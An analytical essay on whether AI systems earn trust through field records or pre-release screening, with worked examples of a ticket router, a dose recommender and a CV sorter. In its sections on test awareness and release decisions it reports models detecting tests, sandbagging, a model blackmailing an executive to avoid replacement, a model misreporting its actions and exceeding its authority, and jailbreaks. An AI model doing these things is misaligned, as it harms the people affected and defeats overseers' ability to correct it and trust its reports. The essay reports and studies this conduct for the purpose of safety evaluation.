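The overflow fault had always been there, but the restarts had hidden it. At the time, IEC 61508 required only that the old and new uses be "sufficiently similar", and an assessor could have believed in good faith that they were.

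The Ariane 5's engineers reused the navigation unit of the Ariane 4 rocket and tested it less because it had worked well there. The Ariane 4's programmers had left some variables unprotected against overflow, partly to save computing time and partly because they thought physical limits kept the values small. The Ariane 5 accelerated much faster sideways. One of the values overflowed, both navigation computers shut down, and the rocket was lost on its first flight in June 1996.

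AI services that vendors update frequently will rarely meet the proven-in-use conditions. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, compared five ways of bringing machine learning into line with the safety standards. Proven in use was one of the two with the lowest overall score for cost and difficulty, but it requires the software to remain bit-for-bit identical, so retraining is not allowed. They add that engineers cannot trace in detail what retraining has changed, so they have to revalidate the whole system.

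How much this matters depends on how long a version lasts compared with how long its record takes to build. If the vendor updates the router every month, each version handles about 30,000 tickets. The manager needs a record of only a few hundred to a few thousand, which each version can build within days. The dose recommender would need 3 million recommendations without a lethal error. At 1,000 a day, no version would last long enough to build that record, because a vendor updating monthly would replace the system about a hundred times in the period required.

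The hospital could ask the vendor to freeze one version for eight years, but that version would keep every fault discovered in the meantime. Ladkin describes how strict rules can also put a careful supplier at a disadvantage. His supplier repairs the sensor, collects half a million clean hours and applies for SIL 2, but falls 2.5 million hours short. A competitor with poorer records gets the contract because the standard also accepts software based on how it was developed.

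### From small matters to large ones

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to approve small refunds, and the agent does so well that the company considers letting it approve large ones. All 3,000 of its refunds so far were correct, but nearly all were low-stakes, and only 20 were for more than $10,000. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.1% for all refunds but about 14% for the large ones, because there were so few of them.

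A system may also behave differently when more is at stake. Large refunds come with longer documents and more determined fraudsters, and a model may handle them worse without any hidden intention. But researchers have found that models can recognise some features of their own situation, including whether somebody is testing them.

Needham and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts from tests and from real use and asked models and people to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models are probably at least as good at this. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that people can prompt or train a model to do badly specifically on tests of dangerous abilities.

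Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In an Anthropic experiment from 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. The belief may not have caused this difference, since some detail that made a run seem artificial might also have made blackmail less likely. Even so, the difference makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

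This partly supports relying on field records, because the router's tickets come from real customers and ordinary use would expose a system that performed well only in tests. But a model that can distinguish a test from real use can probably also distinguish a $5 ticket from a $5 million payment. If its behavior depends on that difference, no number of small cases will show how it handles large ones, which is one reason the debate-based safety case is limited to low-stakes settings. The experiments varied how real a situation seemed, not how much money was involved, so they support this concern only indirectly. That is still enough reason for a company deciding whether to use the system for large payments to look for better evidence.

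### Whether trust requires understanding

People could predict many of these limits if they knew how a system reached its outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether people need to know this before they trust the system.

Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a computer simulation's result if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the steps. They name four grounds for thinking a process reliable: formal verification and validation, checks that the result survives changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. A field record provides the third, so even a reliabilist might not be satisfied with a record alone.

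London (2019) makes a similar case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have also harmed patients with treatments that had convincing explanations. He therefore thinks validating an AI system's accuracy at a specific task matters more than explaining its reasoning.

Critics reply that someone who does not know why a system works cannot know when its record stops applying. Their best example, from Caruana and colleagues (2015), is a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction accurate. The researchers discovered the problem because the model was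 simple enough for them to read its rules. They suspected that a more accurate neural network trained on the same data had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it on patients.

London could answer that nobody had validated the model for deciding whom to send home, only for predicting deaths under existing care. That is correct, but it helps only if someone notices that these are different tasks, and the researchers noticed because they could read the rule.

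Even people who understand a system can misjudge when its record stops applying. The engineers of the Ariane 5 made this mistake although they could read every line of the navigation software. With AI models, knowledge of the internals may not lead to better outputs. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2026 clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it.

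Konrad and colleagues' own proposal draws on both sides. Societies don't need a theory of how surgeons' brains work to let them operate, but they license surgeons for particular work, monitor their results and can withdraw the licence. Konrad and colleagues propose six similar conditions for AI systems. The right-hand column applies them to the router.

| Condition | What it requires | The router |
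|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | Permission covers a named use, and logs show what share of real cases falls within it | Choosing a team for tickets in English about current products |
| Independent checks | Someone can check the outputs without relying on the developer's word | Staff sort a random sample without seeing the router's choice |
| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures and drift | A review if 20 or more of the weekly 300 are misrouted |
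| Accountability | A named person or organisation is responsible | The support manager |
| Contestability | People affected can ask for reasons and appeal | A customer can ask a person to redirect a ticket |
| Revocation | Triggers and a decision-maker, both named in advance | The manager can return all tickets to human sorters |

Each condition scores 1 if it is met and documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so excellent monitoring cannot make up for having no way to switch the system off. An institution may consider a system with a full score but does not have to use it.

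*The Open-Box Fallacy* is a position paper and offers no evidence that systems which meet all six conditions do less harm. It describes its ratings of medicine, credit and other fields as illustrative. Its all-or-nothing rule is meant for sensitive uses, and a support department hardly needs a formal appeals procedure when a clerk can forward the ticket.

For low-risk uses, I find no good objection to the reliabilists' position once it includes these limits, and even the critics could accept it. The critics are right that the manager cannot know in advance every case where the router's record stops applying, but finding out costs little. After the launch in Brazil, the router makes about 84 more errors a day, which cost $420. The next weekly sample would contain about 37 misroutes, far above the threshold of 20. The company would lose roughly $3,000 before somebody investigated. The log of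 languages would reveal the change even sooner, because the share of Portuguese tickets would jump on the first day. An explanation of how the language model reads Portuguese would cost much more and might not have predicted the problem. This argument assumes that the company also counts its Brazilian customers' losses.

The dose recommender's good record could end just as suddenly, and the hospital might find out because a patient has died. Revoking permission the next day would be too late for that patient. In this case the critics are right to demand some knowledge of the system's limits before it is used, though this need not be an explanation of the model's inner workings. The Ariane engineers could have found their limit before launch by running the old software with the new rocket's flight path.

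## Screening for predicted harms before release

Someone would have had to suspect that fast sideways acceleration mattered before testing the Ariane 5's software for it. Screening collects such suspicions and tests them in an orderly way. It usually has seven steps, in much the same order as ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. The table applies the steps to the dose recommender, using invented numbers.

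| Step | The dose recommender |
|---|---|
| Define the use | Suggesting doses of listed drugs for hospital inpatients, with a clinician approving each one |
| List the hazards | Ten kinds of dangerous case, such as a newborn with failing kidneys, or a weight that staff typed in pounds instead of kilograms |
| Rate severity and likelihood | A wrong dose could kill, and each kind of case turns up in about 1 recommendation in 10,000 |
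| Set thresholds | At most 1 lethal recommendation per 1,000 cases of each kind |
| Test | 5,300 constructed cases of each kind, with safe doses that pharmacists worked out beforehand |
| Decide | Release, release for fewer patients, or return to the developer |
| Record the residual risk | Drug combinations that nobody tested, and the name of the person who accepted the risk |

The thresholds account for both how often a dangerous case occurs and how often the system gets it wrong. If each of the ten kinds makes up 1 in 10,000 recommendations and the system makes a lethal error in at most 1 in 1,000 of those, together they add at most 1 lethal recommendation in a million, the hospital's ceiling. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar correction for language models. It multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse a category of harmful request by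 how common that category is in real conversations. Without this step, a 1% failure rate looks equally bad for requests that users make every minute and requests they make twice a year.

If the recommender gives no lethal dose in any of the 53,000 test cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rates for all ten kinds of case are below 1 in 1,000. A single kind of case would need only about 3,000 tests. With ten kinds, each needs more tests than that, because every additional kind gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

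A field record could not supply this evidence in time. At 1,000 recommendations a day, each kind of case turns up about once every ten days, so the hospital would wait 145 years to see 5,300 of each kind. Any errors would also reach patients. Constructed cases take pharmacists' time instead. At five minutes each, 53,000 would take about 4,400 hours, or more than two years' work for one person.

The result depends on the quality of the list and of the cases. If a program generates 5,300 newborn cases from one template, they may provide little more evidence than a single case, like the 200 tickets about one outage. The calculation also leaves out any kind of dangerous case beyond the ten on the list, so the hospital has to record what it did not test.

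The hospital should set its thresholds before it sees any results. OpenAI had not done this for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AI testing with early drug approval, when the absence of harm in small trials counted as evidence that a drug was safe. Failures such as thalidomide led to larger trials with analyses fixed in advance. The paper argues that people should ask which claims a given AI safety evaluation can establish, and rejects the view that such evaluations are close to worthless.

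### AI medical devices in the United States

A company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell an AI medical device in the United States. For most moderate-risk devices, the company files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

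Nearly all AI medical devices take the FDA's 510(k) route, which does not require prospective testing on people. In a prospective study, researchers decide what to measure before they follow patients. A retrospective study runs the device on old records, so it cannot show how clinicians will respond to the device's advice. By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices. HealthDay reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, and that only three studies measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. An earlier count reported by MedTech Dive used a looser standard, which counted any test in patient care or on newly collected data as prospective. It found that 148 of the 292 devices with validation data had prospective tests, 22 of them randomised trials.

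*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined recalls of 950 AI medical devices after clearance. By November 2024, 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general, but an estimated 96.6% of the AI devices got through their first year without a recall.

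After adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is consistent with clinical testing catching faults early, but companies that test more may also be more careful in other ways. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the letter's numbers.

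*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Of the 903 devices it followed, 43 had a recall: 2.6% of those with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. The difference shrank once the analysis allowed for other features, such as whether the software came with its own hardware. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The intervals around both estimates run from under 2% to over 12%, so having a clinical study may have made no difference.

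Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among the 43 recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, concerned how people used them. Testing the software alone would probably miss such problems, which is a reason to include clinicians in the screening.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. But a low recall rate is weak evidence of safety if few people are looking for errors. In the review that Konrad and colleagues cite, only 9.0% of the device documents contained a prospective study after release. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data.

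Updates are also a problem for screening. The FDA lets a company describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and then make them without applying again each time. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

### Release decisions for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of the screening themselves. Several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy has two such levels, High and Critical. In September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this meant the model could,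 with the right tools and access, find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI released the model anyway, but said it would give only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. Crossing a threshold therefore changes the conditions of a release but does not necessarily prevent it.

Tests did stop the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work. Free Press Journal's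 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

These failures concerned the model's conduct, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. Conduct and capability can be connected. According to Mint, the new model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying when its first approach fails is more useful, but also more likely to try something its user would have forbidden.

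A field record might eventually have revealed the same faults, but only after the model had exceeded its authority in real users' work. If the model had also misreported what it did, many of those errors would have gone unnoticed. The decision is good evidence that screening can catch a fault that a field record would reveal late or miss. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standard for release is high enough, because the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the two evaluations.

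Anthropic has since applied a similar check before training. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model, called pre-training, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) quotes no safety incident as the cause; it reports Amodei as saying that none had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training begins. He may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

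Mathur describes only the delay to training, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The delay addresses risks that arise before release, such as theft of the model or harm during internal use, which a check just before release would come too late to prevent. Unlike the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, it did not follow a failed test of a finished model.

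### How well predictions match later failures

For medical devices, predicted and observed harms are difficult to compare. A recall shows that a device needed correction, but not whether its developer had listed the fault beforehand. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found that a lot of data was missing and much of the rest was inaccurate, vague or misleading.

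Researchers have begun to use tests of language models to make numerical forecasts. A developer may test a few thousand requests before releasing a model that will handle billions a day, so the test can easily miss a rare failure. The same request can get a different answer each time, and one that the model usually refuses may get dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of such an answer, p, for each test request, often by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

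The method then forecasts how high the largest probabilities will be in a much bigger set of requests. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that among the riskiest requests this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the bigger set.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest ten each have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest one has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance. Ten in 1,000 is one in 100, so the exponent halves when the number of requests grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance. Trying each of the original 1,000 requests once would very probably have produced no harmful answers.

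Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the riskiest request, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But they generated the small and large sets in the same way, so the results show that the method can account for scale, but not how well it would work when real users ask different things.

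In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of how often OpenAI models would misbehave with how often they did after release. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

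The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts also covered, the new method was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

It was harder to improve on the assumption that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than the previous model's observed rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was also more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The previous model's field record was therefore about as good a guide overall, but the method was most useful where developers most need a warning, in categories where behaviour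 had changed.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate later observed was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this mainly to differences between the test software and the live service. Without those differences, they estimate, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

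The GPT-5.4 forecasts were fixed before the results from real use were examined, although the method had been updated after the model's release. The grading models can make mistakes, and using the same graders before and after release could hide an error that affects both the forecasts and the observed results.

Forecasts of this quality would be good enough for the router. If the manager expects 1% of tickets to be misrouted but the true rate is 5%, misroutes will cost $250 a day instead of $50, and the manager will soon find out. But if a forecast of 1 lethal recommendation in a million were 21 times too low, the dose recommender would endanger a patient's life about every seven weeks instead of every three years.

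### Objections to screening

A common objection is that screening finds only the harms testers thought of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that tests before deployment cannot anticipate every failure. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Testers can reduce the problem by reading ordinary outputs for anything strange, without starting from a list of expected harms. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of this kind would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But they established this afterwards, and the fault was fairly common. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so developers still need tests for the worst cases.

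Test conditions also differ from real use, and some models can recognise a test. Replaying real conversations helps with both problems. In the OpenAI study, a model asked to sort transcripts classed at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It classed replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones. However, replay cannot show how a model will behave with new tools or new kinds of users, because old conversations include neither. A hospital that tests a dose recommender on past patients' records has the same problem, because those records don't include clinicians' reactions to its advice.

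Developers often test their own models, and they lose money if a model fails. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can reject its own model, but one case cannot show how often companies approve models they should have rejected. Outside testing partly addresses this conflict of interest. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain.

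Researchers without access to private data can also make rough forecasts. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Amodei has called for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for regulators to be able to block a release.

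Testing can itself do harm. In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into outside organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. One remedy is to simulate the tools that a model uses, so that it can attempt something harmful without affecting a live system. Williams and colleagues tried this with coding tasks from inside OpenAI, using a second model to produce the responses that files and online services would have given. The second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code and past tool responses. When another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

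Screening also delays the benefits of a good system. Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading American AI companies. In a hospital, patients could die because of the delay. Suppose clinicians working alone order a lethal dose once in 100,000 prescriptions, and the dose recommender would halve that rate. At 1,000 prescriptions a day, a six-month delay for testing would lead to about one death that the recommender would have prevented. But if an undiscovered fault made the recommender suggest a lethal dose once in 10,000 prescriptions, and clinicians followed its advice, about 18 patients would die in six months, compared with about two if clinicians worked alone. The hospital can justify the delay if it thinks such a fault is reasonably likely and the tests would probably find it. Testing the router for six months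 might prevent misroutes that cost $5 each, but it would delay the savings in staff time.

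## How to choose between testing first and learning in use

Longer testing of the dose recommender can save lives or lead to more deaths, so the hospital has to decide when to stop. Economists have modeled such decisions mathematically. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) describes a planner who wants the best result for society and has to decide whether to release a product that may be good or bad.

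A single number, q, represents the planner's knowledge. It is the probability that the product is good, and each new piece of noisy evidence raises or lowers it. Before release, the evidence comes from tests, which cost a fixed amount of money per day. After release, the evidence is free to collect, but the product does good every day if it is good and harm every day if it is bad, so learning from use carries expected harm.

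The best policy has three cutoffs. Before release, the planner permanently rejects the product if q falls to the lowest cutoff, s, releases it if q rises to the highest, S, and otherwise keeps testing. After release, the planner permanently withdraws the product if q falls to the middle cutoff, z.

Suppose a good dose recommender would save one life a year and a bad one would cause nine deaths. Counting only expected lives, using it breaks even when q is 90%. The hospital might choose invented cutoffs of 50% for s, 80% for z and 97% for S. It waits for 97% before release because reducing the remaining risk is worth a little more testing. After release, it tolerates a fall to 80% because later evidence may still show that the recommender is good, and withdrawing it would give up that chance. At 70%, the hospital should keep testing an unreleased recommender but withdraw a released one, because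 tests endanger nobody.

If testing cost too much to be worthwhile, the three cutoffs would all equal z, which is below the break-even point. The planner would then release some products whose expected harm at first slightly outweighed their expected benefit, and later withdraw those that turned out to be bad. A support department that tries out a new router is in much the same position.

An unregulated firm in this model, by contrast, releases its product at once and never withdraws it. It earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, and pays for none of the harm. Tests would cost it money and delay its income, and no result would change its decision. This conclusion depends on customers being unable to recognise a bad product and stop buying it, which Henry and colleagues consider reasonable where the evidence is technical. It might apply to a vendor that collects a fixed subscription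 for its router, but it does not apply to the company that uses the router, which pays for the misroutes.

### Making the firm pay

A regulator can change a firm's behaviour by making it pay for the harm its product causes. If the firm already receives the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one aligns its interests with society's, so it will choose the planner's cutoffs. But a good drug may be worth far more to patients than the manufacturer earns from it. Full liability would then lead the manufacturer to test too little and withdraw the drug too early. Henry and colleagues find that when the benefit to others is large enough, the regulator should drop liability and control approval and withdrawal directly.

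They also find that the regulator should then set a lower approval cutoff than the one the planner would set, because the firm pays for the tests and will abandon some products that deserved more testing if approval is too hard to get. They note that liability matters most for ordinary consumer products and clinical trials matter most for drugs, with aircraft in between. This pattern fits their model, but comparing a few industries does not test the theory.

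In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell names four things that decide whether liability or prior regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. His formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows how liability weakens when firms can't pay in full or victims might not sue. Suppose a vendor with $2 million sells dosing software that could do $10 million of harm, and victims sue half the time. The vendor expects to pay $1 million per accident, so it will take precautions as if the harm were a tenth of its real size.

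A regulator can require precautions in advance, but it knows less than each firm about that firm's risks. In Shavell's model, the regulator can only set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. It is often best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator then sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the risk of being sued leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. If firms can always pay and victims always sue, liability alone is enough.

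The router needs neither, as far as the company's own losses go. Liability is weak for the dose recommender because a family that does not suspect a wrong dose will not sue. The unnoticed failures that make a field record unreliable therefore also weaken the firm's reason to be careful.

### The cost of undoing a release

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies a regulator that learns a product's effect on society only after a period of use. If the firm is willing to go ahead, the regulator should block the product in advance only when its expected effect is negative and undoing it later would cost more than a certain amount.

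The same reasoning applies to a company that tries out a new support tool. Suppose the tool has a 40% chance of gaining the company $10,000 a month and a 60% chance of losing it $10,000 a month. On average it loses $2,000 a month, but it may still be worth trying for one month if the company keeps it for five more only if it works. The trial month has an expected loss of $2,000, and the 40% chance of a further $50,000 is worth $20,000. That makes the trial worth $18,000 before the cost of removing the tool, which the company has a 60% chance of having to pay. The company should go ahead if removal would cost less than $30,000.

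Firms can deliberately make a decision more expensive to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook did this when it began integrating WhatsApp with its own platform, which raised the cost of a later break-up. A company that dismisses its human sorters in the router's first week also makes the router more expensive to remove, perhaps without noticing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also say that relying on later reversal has a drawback, because the threat of it may deter a firm from a project that would probably have benefited everyone. In that case, the regulator may do better to promise not to reverse its approval.

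### Whether AI should spread slowly

Economists have applied similar models to AI as a whole and reached opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back.

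In this model, society learns by waiting. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has dropped to about 8%. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, so the sectors where it could do the least damage should adopt it first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

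In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the technology improves by 3.8% a year. A better technology should spread more slowly in their model because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits keep growing quickly. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, which in their model lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and keeps the others out until a set date. They based the example's figures partly on forecasts and surveys, and ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

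Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption so that harms come to light only when people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. The following example uses his two-period model with invented amounts and no discounting of the future. If everyone adopted AI, it would bring benefits of $100 million a year, but there is a 35% chance that it would also do $300 million of damage a year. On average, full adoption would lose $5 million a year.

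| How people learn of the harm | Can they stop using AI? | Best adoption in year 1 | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | None | $0 |
| Only through use | Yes | Full | $60 million |
| Only through use | No | 46% | $10 million |
| Laboratory tests with a 46% chance of finding it | Either | None | $27 million |

If people can stop using AI, full adoption is best. It costs $5 million on average in the first year but shows whether to continue, and there is a 65% chance that AI is harmless and brings in $100 million in the second year. If people cannot stop, full adoption would lose $10 million over the two years. Partial adoption would still be worthwhile because it may reveal the harm before everyone is committed. But if laboratory tests were just as likely to reveal the harm, nobody should use AI in the first year.

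The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people can discover harms without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms at the same rate however many sectors adopt it. They do so for simplicity, but also think it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans argues that laboratory tests work less well when harms depend on how people respond. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first but give them better personal teaching later. A test could measure the direct effect without showing what schools and students would eventually do.

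Each assumption is right for some harms. A hospital can use constructed cases to find out whether its recommender recommends lethal doses for newborns, but not whether clinicians will stop checking the doses after a year of good advice. So the hospital has reason to test for wrong doses first, and to watch for careless checking once the recommender is in use.

The practical advice differs less than the models do. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few sectors might help people learn about misuse, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments, rather than a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them.

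*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through both use and time. In its model, a firm decides how widely to deploy a technology and cannot scale it back later. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is willing to take more risk than society would like. The regulator caps how far deployment may go by each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because waiting may reveal a harm, and this caution benefits society too.

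Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result however the firm learns. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The regulator still needs to estimate the benefits, the harms and their probabilities to choose the cap.

In these models of AI adoption, a use is irreversible when people cannot stop it. A hospital can switch off its dose recommender, so its use counts as reversible even if it has already caused deaths. Such harm counts as a loss in the models, but later benefits can offset it. A hospital may reasonably refuse to make that trade on behalf of a patient who never agreed to it.

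### Criteria for a particular use

An organisation rarely knows enough to calculate a planner's cutoffs, but it can usually find out eight things about a use: the worst loss from a single error; whether people can reverse the harm; what share of errors they notice; how long a correction takes; how many cases the system handles; whether its errors tend to occur in clusters; who bears the losses and whether they agreed to the risk; and what screening would cost.

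Some answers should act as vetoes. A veto does not forbid the use, but it means that a field record alone is not enough and that screening has to come first. There are three:

1. **Grave and irreversible harm.** A single error, or one fault that repeats until someone repairs it, could do serious harm that nobody can put right.
2. **Errors that nobody can measure.** People do not notice the errors, and checking a random sample would not reveal them either.
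3. **Serious losses for people who have no say.** The people who would suffer have not agreed to the risk and have no effective way to challenge a decision.

The third veto is a moral judgement and does not follow from the economic models, in which a large enough gain to one group can outweigh a loss to another. People impose risks on strangers all the time, for example by driving, so the veto covers only serious losses. A customer who waits an extra hour because of a misrouted ticket has not agreed to the delay either, but a company can reasonably weigh it against its savings.

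If no veto applies, the remaining considerations trade off against each other. A longer delay before correction is acceptable if each error causes a smaller loss. Higher volume increases the losses from a fault but also reveals it sooner. At 1,000 tickets a day, the router builds a record of 3,000 tickets in three days, but at ten a day this would take ten months. Correlated errors increase the loss from a fault, so the assessor should check both the loss from one error and the total loss from the worst likely fault against the first veto.

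The choice also depends on the cost of screening, and even a low-risk use may deserve some if it is cheap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new version of the router has a fault that costs an extra $2,400 before it is repaired, and that a test would catch the fault nine times out of ten. The test is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $2,400 = $432. Staff could check 300 old tickets in ten hours, which costs $300 at $30 an hour, so the company should run the test. If the chance were only 10%, the test would be worth $216 and the company could skip it.

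### Three uses compared

Software that sorts job applications is harder to classify than the router or the dose recommender. Suppose a company receives 1,000 CVs a month, and its sorter passes 100 to recruiters and rejects the other 900.

| Criterion | Router | Dose recommender | CV sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single loss | Usually $5, occasionally a customer | A patient's life | A chance of a job |
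| Reversibility | Staff forward the ticket | None after a death | Possible until someone else gets the job |
| Share of errors noticed | About half, and a random sample can estimate the rest | Unknown, because a wrong dose can look like illness | Almost none, unless recruiters check rejected CVs |
| Correction delay | Days | Too long for the first patient, however short | Months |
| Volume | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a month |
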